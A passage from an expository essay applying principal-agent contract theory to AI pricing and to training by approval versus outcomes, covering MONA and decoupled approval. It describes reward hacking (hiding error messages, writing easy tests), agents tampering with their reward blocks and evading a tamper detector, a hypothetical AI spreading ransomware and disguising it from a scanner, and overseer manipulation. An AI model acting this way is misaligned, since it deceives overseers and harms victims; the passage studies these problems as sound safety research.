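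The camera program changed both how closely the charity monitored teachers and how it paid them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues used changes in the financial reward for working another day over the month. A teacher who had missed too many days to pass ten that month earned nothing extra by coming in on the last few days, but could start earning again when the new month began. They estimated how strongly teachers responded to money from how attendance changed with this reward. With the bonus set to zero, their model closely predicted attendance in the schools without cameras, which they had not used to build it. This is good evidence that the pay, rather than the monitoring, caused most of the increase in attendance.

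According to the model, paying 75 rupees for each day beyond 21, instead of 50 rupees for each day beyond 10, would produce the same average attendance of 17 days a month and save the charity about 22% per teacher. The saving comes from not paying extra for days that most teachers would work anyway.

No teachers in this trial were paid for results, so it can't show whether paying for test scores would have worked better. It also can't show whether attendance pay would help where teachers already come to work and the problem is what they do there.

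### Adding input data to an output contract

Another approach is to give the principal information about inputs and let her decide how to use it. Owners of Nairobi's commuter minibuses usually can't see how their drivers drive. The driver customarily hands over an agreed sum each day and keeps the rest of the fares. This is close to the franchise contract, and it gives him a strong reason to collect fares but little reason to take care of the vehicle, since the owner pays for repairs.

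In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted minibuses with tracking devices and let randomly chosen owners see the data through a mobile app. According to an earlier version of the study, there were 255 vehicles, and the devices recorded location, daily productivity and measures of safety.

Owners with the data asked their drivers for a smaller daily payment and expected more work and more careful driving in return. According to a summary by PEDL, a research programme on private firms in poorer countries, drivers responded by working longer hours and doing less of the risky driving that leads to repairs. The owners' costs fell, their profits rose, and some of the businesses appear to have expanded.

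These results fit the informativeness principle and the theory of distorted measures. The tracking data captured wear on the vehicle, which the daily payment had left out. The owners kept the output contract and added measures of the inputs it missed.

The result also bears on the worry that better information can weaken incentives when the principal can't commit to ignoring it. The owners had made no promise about how they would use the data, and drivers still worked harder, possibly because the data were mostly about the driving itself. In Crémer's model, by contrast, incentives weaken when the principal learns the excuse for a bad result and then forgives it.

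The experiment assigned information at random but let each owner choose whether and how to change the contract, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the smaller daily payment and how much from drivers knowing that the owner could monitor them. No group of drivers worked for a fixed wage with the tracker as the only check, so the experiment does not show whether owners still needed output pay.

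## Buying AI work by the token or by the result

A minibus owner in Nairobi can fit a tracker and see how the driver treats the vehicle. A company that buys work from an AI provider usually has nothing similar. It sends a request, a language model runs on the provider's computers, and a text comes back. In this market the customer is the principal and the provider is the agent. (The software people call an "AI agent" is the provider's tool, not the agent in the economic sense.)

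Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short units such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Providers commonly charge software developers a fixed price per token. Each token takes computing power to produce, so this is payment for an input. Input pay worked for the teachers in Rajasthan because attendance was easy to check and led to more learning. Tokens are a worse input to pay for because they are harder to check and less reliably lead to the result the buyer wants.

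*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the customer values the text, but a provider can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would then pay twice as much for the same word. If the provider had to publish the probability of each token, customers could reject implausible splits, but this helps only partly. In the experiments, a simple algorithm could still overcharge customers by up to 11.2% for a small model from Meta's Llama family, though by only 0.28% under settings that exclude more of the unlikely tokens. These results show what a dishonest provider could do and are not evidence that any provider does it.

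Their remedy is to charge per character, which anyone can count. That removes the reason to misreport, but the provider still earns more for a long answer than for a short one. Customers also can't count text they never see. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and providers show customers at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google documentation under which customers pay for these hidden tokens too.

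### What the provider can hide

Besides reporting the token count, the provider chooses which model answers and how much computing to spend on the answer.

A provider can send some requests to a cheaper model and bill every request at the price of the better one. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that no single response reveals this, and that audits are difficult because honest providers also run the same model under different settings. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Of 24 model offerings tested from three resellers, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.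 A failed test doesn't prove which model ran, and the results don't apply to official providers.

The provider also influences how long an AI system reasons. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets both the price of a token and the default amount of reasoning, which customers can keep or change.

Neither a token price nor a flat subscription pays the provider more for a better answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that a token price rewards wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards cutting quality, because the provider's revenue is fixed and it can raise its profit only by lowering its costs.

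### Paying a share of the result

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) proposed that customers commit in advance to a payment that depends on a quality score for each response. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, build on this with a provider that chooses both a model and a number of tokens, neither of which the customer sees. The customer pays a share b of the value of the result. More tokens help, but each helps less than the one before:

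accuracy = M·(1 − exp(−k·x))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the accuracy the model approaches with unlimited tokens, and k is how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the provider c. If one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer, the provider adds tokens until the last one earns it only c, which happens at

x = ln(b/t)/k, where t = c/(M·k)

If the provider's share b is below t, the provider doesn't use the model. Above t, accuracy is M·(1 − t/b), and the customer keeps (1 − b)·M·(1 − t/b), which is highest at b = √t.

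That would settle the matter if the provider had only one model. If it has two, a small share makes the cheap model more profitable, and above some threshold the provider switches to the better one. The customer must decide whether the better model is worth the larger share.

The table applies this to the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on competition maths questions. It uses Sreenivas and Larson's fitted accuracy curves and their assumption that the larger model costs four times as much per token. It also includes the tokens a model uses before it can produce any correct answers.

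| Arrangement | Share b | Model | Accuracy | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share for the small model | 0.14 | Small | 43% | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| Best share if the customer could insist on the large model | 0.23 | Large | 63% | 49.0 | 4.6 |
| Lowest share at which the provider chooses the large model | 0.37 | Large | 70% | 44.6 | 14.0 |

The customer does best by paying 0.37. It loses 4.4 because it can't see the model, and the provider earns a rent. If the provider could pay a fee up front and keep the whole value, total surplus would reach the first best of 61.7, but limited liability rules this out.

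To get such curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small models with downloadable weights on 2,962 maths questions and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The formula fitted closely. They then paired the models and had a learning algorithm act as the provider, choosing models and token budgets to maximise profit. The theory predicted a switch between models in four of the six maths pairings, and the algorithm switched at a share within about 12% of the predicted one. In the other two, it always used one model, as predicted. A second algorithm, acting as the customer, learned to offer close to the best share.

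In one of those pairings, the better model cost 50% more per token but was always the more profitable choice, because it needed far fewer tokens to reach an answer. The price of a token can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a result.

These experiments show that profit-seeking software can find the predicted choices, but they don't show that real providers make them. Sreenivas and Larson picked most of the costs so that a switch would occur, and they didn't test the contract against token billing. The questions also had known answers that the customer could check for free. In an extension, they show that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share, but a large enough cost makes the contract not worth offering.

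### Inspecting only when it is worth the cost

Checking the result of most work is expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer first gets a cheap, rough signal and pays for a closer inspection only when that signal takes certain values. Holmström had earlier proposed something similar, investigating only after bad results.

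Their first test used 805 prompts and three older OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it, and inspected each short answer, paying $0.47 if it beat the reference. This got the provider to use the most expensive model and left the customer with $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt.

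Inspecting the short answers makes sense because one of the cheaper models tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. The 14% figure depends on the assumed $2 and on these models.

The second experiment used 500 software bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks whether a model's repair passes a set of tests. The customer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the customer did best to run the extra ones only if both early tests passed. When tests cost more, it did best to run them only if both failed. When they cost even more, it did best not to run them at all.

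Sometimes an inspection reveals exactly what the provider did. This removes the hidden-action problem, but the customer may be no better off after paying for the inspection. Suppose the good model costs the provider 1 and produces a result worth 2 to the customer, while the bad model costs nothing and produces nothing. If the customer can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1, it pays 1 for the work and 1 to check it, and gains nothing overall. If the inspection cost 0.25, the customer would gain 0.75.

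The customer can reduce the cost of inspection by checking jobs at random. It could inspect one job in ten and pay 10 for each good result it finds, which would still cover the provider's cost on average and would cut the average cost of inspection to 0.1. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 would cut it to 0.01. Saig and colleagues show that there is no best contract of this kind, because the customer can always gain by inspecting less often and paying more. Like Mirrlees's extreme penalties, these contracts rely on enormous payments that almost never happen. Saig and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming either that the customer can't commit to how often it inspects, or that inspection can only reduce the payment. Under the second assumption, random checks don't help in the example above, though they still do in some other cases.

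### Services the customer can cancel

These contracts cover a fixed job, but customers usually buy AI services by the month or by the request and can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make two natural ways of paying for results fail.

The first is to pay for each success. Suppose the customer wants one problem solved and leaves once it is. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. On a small set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt. Sonnet needs two attempts on average, compared with 1.6 for Opus, but still costs about 64% less per success.

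The second is to pay only if every task succeeds, which is the cheapest way to motivate a provider over a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks. But if the customer leaves at the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues looked for the contract with the smallest maximum payment that works no matter when the customer leaves. That contract pays a fixed sum if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. Pay in Holmström's formula depends on the same comparison of likelihoods. For the two Claude models, the contract pays if at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded.

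If the customer leaves after one task, an honest provider that used Opus still has a 39% chance of getting nothing. The customer can relax the test to protect the provider, but must then promise a larger sum. The contract also assumes that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

### What providers charge for in 2026

Customers rarely have that power. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the provider sets the price in this market, whereas the principal designs the contract in the standard model. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) examined public pricing pages in mid-September 2026, including those of 50 leading AI companies. Of these companies' 52 products, 29 had public pricing. Gupta works at the payments company Stripe, which the study excludes.

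| Pricing model | Products |
|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage limit | 16 |
| Metered use | 7 |
| Prepaid credits | 2 |
| Fee per user plus usage | 2 |
| Flat fee per user | 1 |
| Payment for outcomes | 1 |

Gupta found payment for outcomes only in customer service, where both sides can audit whether a case is resolved. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each conversation its Fin assistant resolves, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. Buyer and seller can still disagree about what counts as resolved, since a customer who gives up may look much like one who got an answer.

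*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that AI coding agents' token use varies widely and is hard to predict. This is one reason payment by use persists, since a provider that quotes a price in advance may lose money on a task. But a provider with thousands of customers can bear that risk more easily than a single customer can. Agreeing on how to measure the result is probably the harder problem.

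### The provider's incentives and the model's behaviour

A model doesn't receive the money, so it isn't obvious that a payment contract can influence what it does. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their approach partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them. They argue that these companies seek profit, and that their models are likely to make the same trade-off between payment and cost, by design or through training.

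Their example is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to reason and to changing the default effort level to medium. Anthropic made both decisions, so the example supports a theory about providers but doesn't show that the model has any interest in profit.

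Sreenivas and Larson also replaced their learning algorithm with three language models, each prompted to maximise profit. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but they used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared telling AI agents about incentives with changing the models and computing they were given. In 240 runs on 60 tasks, adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success, although a test of this size could miss a small one. A policy that allocated models and computing by task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. Su explicitly does not claim that AI agents have needs, feelings or a utility function of their own.

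Contract theory therefore applies most directly to the company that chooses the model and sets its budget. Paying for results gives that company a reason to choose well, but how the model uses its budget depends on how its developers trained it, including which actions they approved.

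## Approving an AI's actions before or after their results

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions with high rewards more likely. The reward works roughly like pay in a contract. An overseer, who may be a person or a program working for the developer, sets the reward. The overseer can rate an action when the model proposes it, or wait and rate it by its results.

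### An agent that does what its overseer would approve of

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described such an overseer in *Approval directed agents* (2014). His agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action if she thought about that action at length, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

An approval-directed chess program looks for moves that its overseer would think are good, whereas an ordinary one looks for moves that win. Christiano accepts that such a program can play only as well as the weaker of itself and its overseer, since a move has to look good to both. It can still be useful, because it predicts the overseer's ratings and she rarely has to give any. She can therefore guide many agents at once, and they can predict what she would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful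 computers to help her. She can also rate small steps, such as which lines of play to examine. Billions of small steps that she would approve of might add up to a much better player than she is.

Christiano's main argument is that an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. If the AI instead does what its overseer would approve of, a careless overseer gets a careless agent, but she will probably notice. He admits that an agent searching hard for high ratings could find actions she rates highly only because she misunderstands them. He proposes that approval also govern how the agent thinks, so that it never looks for actions she would misjudge, because she wouldn't approve of looking. He isn't sure that anyone can build such an agent without goal-directed parts inside it.

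*In defense of maximization* describes a version in which the overseer reviews a small fraction of the system's actions before it takes them. The system chooses every action as if the overseer were going to review it. This resembles Holmström's proposal to investigate at random, but without the very large penalties that a contract needs when checks are rare.

### The benefit of hindsight

Christiano lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the things that could help the overseer. He says little more about it, but hindsight changes the agent's incentives.

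Suppose an AI has to stop a program from crashing. It can repair the fault, which works 90% of the time, or hide the error messages, which makes the program always appear to run but produce wrong figures. An overseer who reads the proposed change and understands it will reject hiding the messages. If she waits a week and rates the change 1 if no errors appeared and 0 otherwise, repairing the fault averages 0.9 and hiding the messages always gets 1.

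Rating an action before seeing its results resembles paying for inputs, since the rating depends on what the agent does and what the overseer thinks will work. Rating it on its consequences resembles paying for outputs, and gives the agent a reason to produce whatever consequences the overseer will see. Christiano doesn't compare his proposal with contracts, so the parallel is an inference.

The problem gets worse over several steps. If the overseer watches a whole sequence of actions before she rates any of them, every step that helped to mislead her gets a share of the credit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method that rewards each step separately, therefore requires that ratings not depend on an action's observed consequences. In one experiment, the model learned to game the ratings when they did depend on those consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite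 Christiano's agent as a similar idea but rule out the hindsight that he allowed.

They also order the ways of rating an action on a scale similar to the one from inputs to outputs. At one end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the job herself. Further along, she predicts how useful it will be if the AI continues the job, or has someone better informed predict it. Beyond that, she can finish the job in a simulator or let the AI do so. At the far end, she lets the AI finish the job in the real world and rates the action by the result.

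Hindsight can mislead the agent even if nobody manipulates anything. In Christiano's example, an agent must choose between taking a detour and driving across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects its overseer to know whether the bridge will hold. If crossing saves $20 of time and a collapse costs $1 million, crossing loses about $9,980 on average. But if the overseer rates whichever choice turns out better 1 and the other 0, crossing gets an average rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. The principal in Loewenfeld's dice example makes the same mistake when she rewards the bet that usually turns out better.

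Christiano suggests two corrections and would probably use both. The overseer can judge by foresight, giving the high rating to the choice that was best given what the agent knew. Or she can keep rating in hindsight but make the ratings reflect how much is at stake, with a very low rating for a collapse and only a slightly reduced one for an unnecessary detour. In contract terms, the second correction makes the agent bear the full value of the result, as a franchise does.

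Foresight also has a weakness, described in *RLHS* (2025). A person who rates an AI's answer immediately relies on her own prediction of its consequences, and the answer itself can distort that prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a laptop's battery lasts all day, she may rate the answer highly and discover the truth a month later. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to her before she rates the answer. Its theoretical analysis finds that such hindsight generally reduces the gap between what earns high ratings and what serves the user.

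An AI can mislead an overseer through what it tells her if she rates its actions in advance, or by manipulating the evidence she sees if she rates them afterwards. Which danger is greater depends on whether the AI can change that evidence. A shopping assistant can't change how long a customer's battery lasts, but an AI that edits a program can change the program's error log.

### What becomes of each part of the theory

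Contract theorists weigh several costs when they compare paying for inputs with paying for outputs. Each cost has a counterpart in AI training, though the sources on AI draw few of these parallels.

| In a contract | In training by approval | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Noise raises the risk premium | Noise slows learning | An inference |
| Pay on a distorted measure misdirects work | Reward hacking | *In defense of maximization* treats approval as a proxy; the link to Baker's model is an inference |
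| The agent has specific knowledge | The AI has good plans that its overseer can't recognise | *Approval directed agents* and Farquhar and colleagues describe the problem; the link to Prendergast's model is an inference |
| The principal can't commit to ignoring what she learns | The overseer can't discount what hindsight shows her | An inference |
| The principal relies on an expert to judge the work | The overseer relies on a better predictor | Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem |

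A model in training earns no wage and can't turn the job down, so its developer doesn't have to pay it a risk premium or a rent. But noise in the ratings still makes it harder to tell which action is better. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1 on average, and the developer wants that gap to be twice its standard error. She needs about 800 tries of each action if each rating has a variance of 1, and about 200 if the variance is 0.25. She can average out the noise by running more tries, while a principal has to keep paying a risk premium for as long as the contract lasts.

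Training an AI on approval may still be expensive when people supply the ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained their agents for roughly 100 million steps, which they list as a limitation. But they also point to earlier systems that learned the Atari game Bowling from less than 15 minutes of human feedback on individual actions. An AI may therefore learn faster from approval than from results, and if a result takes ten years to arrive, the AI can't learn from it in the meantime.

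**Distortion.** Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, such as hiding error messages. In Baker's terms, hiding them raises the measure a lot but harms the real goal. *In defense of maximization* concedes that approval is a proxy too, because people care about good consequences, not about whether they approved of the action that led to them.

Contract theory's usual remedy for a bad measure is to tie less pay to it, but this doesn't carry over to training an AI. The building contractor in Holmström and Milgrom's example still did some careful work on a fixed fee because he was willing to. If a developer divides every reward by ten, however, the model gets 0.1 for hiding the errors and 0.09 for repairing the fault, so hiding still earns more. She would have to change the ratings themselves or add an opposing incentive, such as a penalty for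 moving far from the model's earlier behaviour.

**Specific knowledge.** In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder but recognized as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a program trained on foresight approval would have great difficulty finding such a move, because no overseer would have rated it highly.

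Prendergast's example of two towns gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose an AI knows the value of two plans, and their values vary independently around the same average with standard deviation σ. Choosing the better plan gains σ/√π on average. If the AI has to choose the one its overseer expects to be better, and her estimates have a correlation of ρ with the true values, it gains only ρ·σ/√π. Rating on results is then better if

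(1 − ρ)·σ/√π > the average loss from reward hacking

With σ at $300 and ρ at 0.5, the AI gains $169 by using its own knowledge and $85 by using the overseer's. The overseer should therefore rate on results if hacking costs her less than the difference, about $85. If ρ is 0.9, the threshold falls to $17.

In Prendergast's model, a bad measure could at most wipe out the value of the agent's effort. The harm from reward hacking has no such limit, and a plan that fakes good results may do far more damage than no plan at all. A more capable AI will probably be better at faking results as well as at planning.

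An overseer can commit to ignoring the results of an AI's actions by rating the actions before the results exist. If she waits, she could in theory still ignore the results, but in practice she would have to decide how far to discount a good result that the AI may have staged, and experiments on outcome bias suggest that people are poor at this. Rating first is easier in training than after deployment, because in training the developer controls the order of events.

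Uesato and colleagues start from an arrangement in which the agent describes an action, the supervisor scores it, and the agent acts only after that. Even if the action would tamper with later scores, the supervisor has already scored it honestly. But this is impractical because a person has to be there at every step.

An alternative, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently at each step. It takes one and asks for a score on the other, and training uses that score only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about. Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent draws each action half the time, tampering raises the scores for both by 5 on average. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5,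 which preserves the true difference of 1.

They tested this in a simulated room where agents collected apples and could push around the blocks that stored their scores. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that optimised approval one step at a time tampered in 18%, and decoupling cut this to 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of reach during training. Using a trained detector to penalise tampering failed. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

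The approval in these tests came from a network that the researchers trained on the true rewards, so it was far more reliable than a person's would be. The proof also assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, where an action might raise only its own score.

### Why indifference to risk doesn't settle the matter

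Harris and Raviv proved that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, but this does not by itself show that developers should always reward a trained system for results.

But the proof assumes that the principal cares only about the output, and that the agent can raise it only by producing more. Go meets both conditions, because the rules define winning completely and a program that can only place stones can't fake a win. So it made sense to train AlphaGo on wins, and any human judgement of its moves would have made it play worse.

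Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is rewarded for making a profit with a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending out ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. The reward doesn't account for the harm to the victims. If the developer then penalises the AI whenever a scanner spots malicious code, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

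If the AI is indifferent to risk, the lower noise of input measures is no longer a reason to prefer them, but a measure of results can still miss part of the job. The choice then depends on how far each rating departs from what the overseer wants and how much the AI knows that she doesn't.

She could use both, as the best contracts often do. Suppose the AI that can repair a fault or hide it is scored with weight w on the result and 1 − w on her advance rating. If she can tell when the AI plans to hide the fault, she rates repairing 1 and hiding 0, and hiding scores higher overall only if w is above about 0.91. If she can't tell, she rates both 1, and any positive weight on results makes hiding the better choice for the AI. A small weight on results is therefore harmless when she understands what the AI proposes, which is also when she needs it least. This illustrative calculation leaves out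 the benefit of using results, which lets the AI carry out plans she can't judge.

### Objections to looking one step ahead

Rating each action in advance changes the AI's incentives only if training also stops it from pursuing later rewards, an approach researchers call myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of this approach in 2020 and warned that a model might learn to pursue longer-term aims anyway.

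The first difficulty with approving actions in advance is the practical one of predicting their results. An overseer who rates a speech from its draft has to guess how the audience will react, while one who waits can watch the reaction. To train AlphaGo by approving moves in advance, an overseer would have needed to understand the merits of each move before the program did, but she could see who won without that understanding.

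There is also a mathematical argument that myopic training is no safer in itself. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and suppose an AI with a longer horizon receives this reward instead:

reward = M(s, a) − γ·(highest approval available in the next situation)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next step. Suppose γ is 1, an action has an approval of 10, and the best next action has an approval of 8. The first action then earns a reward of 2 now and leads to a total reward of 8 later, which adds up to 10. Every approval rule thus has an equivalent long-horizon reward that makes the same actions best. If planning far ahead helps an AI earn one, it also helps the AI earn the other.

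The equivalence assumes that the AI can't influence how the ratings are produced. If it can tamper with them at some later step, long-horizon training rewards it for the earlier steps that lead there, and myopic training doesn't. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated room, the myopic agents tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but they didn't seek the blocks out.

Manipulation is harder to rule out. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by how much it will help the finished book. If the AI plans to fill the book with propaganda, the overseer has to predict that propaganda to rate the first paragraph accurately, and the prediction may sway her. If she can't predict in that much detail, she may also be unable to guide the AI through a complicated but honest plan, such as building a rocket, where the choice of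 bolts matters months later.

One reply is that mistakes in approval tend to do less damage than mistakes in reward. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Someone rating its steering wouldn't have approved of the circles. This is probably true of mistakes people can see, but a person handing out the rewards would have stopped the boat too. Another reply is that the overseer needn't stay weaker than the AI. Uesato and colleagues mention letting the trained agent assist her and having AI systems debate in front of her. Farquhar and colleagues concede the drawback and don't recommend myopic training for the systems of 2025. They developed it for AI whose tricks people can no longer detect.

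An AI that aims for high ratings later could also get them by changing the overseer before she gives them, for example by brainwashing her. If it instead judges each plan by what she would think of it now, that plan scores badly, because she doesn't want to be brainwashed. People sometimes judge their own plans this way. Someone who takes pride in honesty because he admires an honest teacher won't trick the teacher into thinking him honest, even if he is sure to get away with it, because he can imagine what the teacher would think of the plan.

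But an AI may consider millions of plans a year, far too many for a real overseer to rate. It has to rely on a learned model of her, and where that model is wrong, no later result corrects it. The model is also limited by what she knows. If the AI can describe an idea for a new material only in concepts she has never met, predicting her approval is no use. Christiano hopes to solve this by having the overseer and the agent help each other improve, but the scheme then depends on her judgement keeping up.

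### How far principal-agent models reach

Christiano feared that AI systems might come to seek influence, game every standard that people set for them and eventually take control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this scenario doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents who fail their principals.

The economic models are a weak basis for that reassurance because most of them leave out the dangers at issue. The principal usually knows every action open to the agent, so he can't surprise her with a catastrophic one. She is usually at least as clever as he is, and courts enforce their contract. The models also end when the work is done. They can be used to calculate that a salesperson earns a rent of $200 a week, but they don't cover what he does with the money. Christiano feared what AI systems would do with the influence they had gained.

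Carroll's work is a partial exception, since his principal doesn't know every action the agent could take, but the protection a linear contract gives her depends on a true measure of output.

Hanson's side can fairly reply that real agents surprise their principals all the time. If models without surprises had explained real contracts badly, economists would therefore have had good reason to add them. This reply is more convincing for salespeople and executives than for an agent much cleverer than its principal, a case economists have rarely had reason to study.

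Others think the theory fits AI well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents have the two features the theory requires, hidden information and goals that differ from the principal's. It adds that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. The theory therefore suggests good questions to ask about an AI system, but it doesn't show how large the danger is, which depends on what the system can do and how well anyone can check it.

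*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, draws on the study of incomplete contracts, which leave some circumstances uncovered. A reward that a developer fixes in advance is also incomplete, since she can't foresee every situation the AI will meet. Approval fills these gaps as they arise, because the agent considers what its overseer would think of an action in the current situation. Christiano counts this among the advantages of his proposal, though it helps only in situations the overseer understands.

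## Training experiments with approval that does or does not depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether myopic training stops an AI from setting up tricks that earn reward later. They trained small models with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). MONA trains a model to maximize only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's approval, which takes the rest of the job into account.

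### What each kind of training rewards

Suppose an AI in situation s takes action a and immediately receives a reward r(s, a). Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the AI more likely to choose whatever maximises

r(s, a) + the average total of all later rewards

(often with less weight on distant rewards). MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the task's prospects. She makes it without seeing the action's outcome.

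Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 0.1, whether they are thorough or trivially easy, and the program earns the share of those tests that it passes. If it would pass 70% of thorough tests and all easy ones, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.8 and easy ones to 1.1, so ordinary training teaches the AI to write easy tests. Under MONA, the tests earn only their own 0.1 in either case, so training does not favour easy ones. If the overseer also sees that easy tests are less useful and gives them only 0.05, MONA teaches the AI to write thorough ones.

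Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-test trick multi-step reward hacking because it takes at least two steps, neither of which would earn the high reward without the other. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough. For example, the AI could write a program that recognises the listed tests and returns stored answers. MONA does not prevent this, because the bad action earns its reward at once.

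The MONA paper proves that ordinary training gives an AI an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the immediate situation and the ratings of the current step. The AI therefore still has an incentive to talk the overseer into a good rating.

Two more theorems are about how capable such an AI can be. If the forecasts equal what the best possible strategy would go on to earn, the AI can find that strategy by looking only one step ahead. If they instead assume that a human expert takes over after the current step, the AI does at least as well as the expert, because it can always choose what the expert would have chosen and sometimes finds something better. Both theorems are about the reward that the developer measures, so they don't show that it is the right reward.

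MONA doesn't guarantee that a trained AI will never carry out a multi-step hack. The first half of a hack might look good in its own right, and once the AI has happened to do it, the second half may take only one more step. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

### Six ways to produce the forecast

The safety of training with approval depends on where A(s, a) comes from. Farquhar and colleagues' six-point scale of approval methods runs roughly from safest to least safe. The table adds what can go wrong at each point.

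| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the job herself after this action | The AI can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | The AI can't learn plans whose point she doesn't see, and may win her over with a bad one |
| A better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, does the forecasting | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
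| She finishes the job in an accurate simulator, or for real, and rates the action by the result | The AI can arrange things so that she completes the trick without noticing |
| The AI finishes the job in a simulator | The AI can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the job in the real world | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first three rows use only predictions, and the last three use observed results. The measured reward that the AI can earn increases down the table, but some of it may come from hacking. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

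An overseer can base her forecast on a tournament between proposals or months of commissioned research, as long as nobody looks at the results of the AI's action. She can also ask the AI to explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead her.

The overseer must also decide how much the AI does before she rates it. She may be unable to judge a whole program, but the AI may not be able to do much in a single line. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than she can evaluate accurately. This could severely restrict a very capable AI.

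### Writing the tests and then the code

The test-writing task used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. For each problem the model wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model rated whether each was valid and correct. The ratings deliberately left out whether the tests covered the problem. The model then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test ratings had a tenth of the weight of the program score. A separate set of good tests, which the model never saw, measured the program's real quality.

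Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was whether the score for the program also counted towards the tests.

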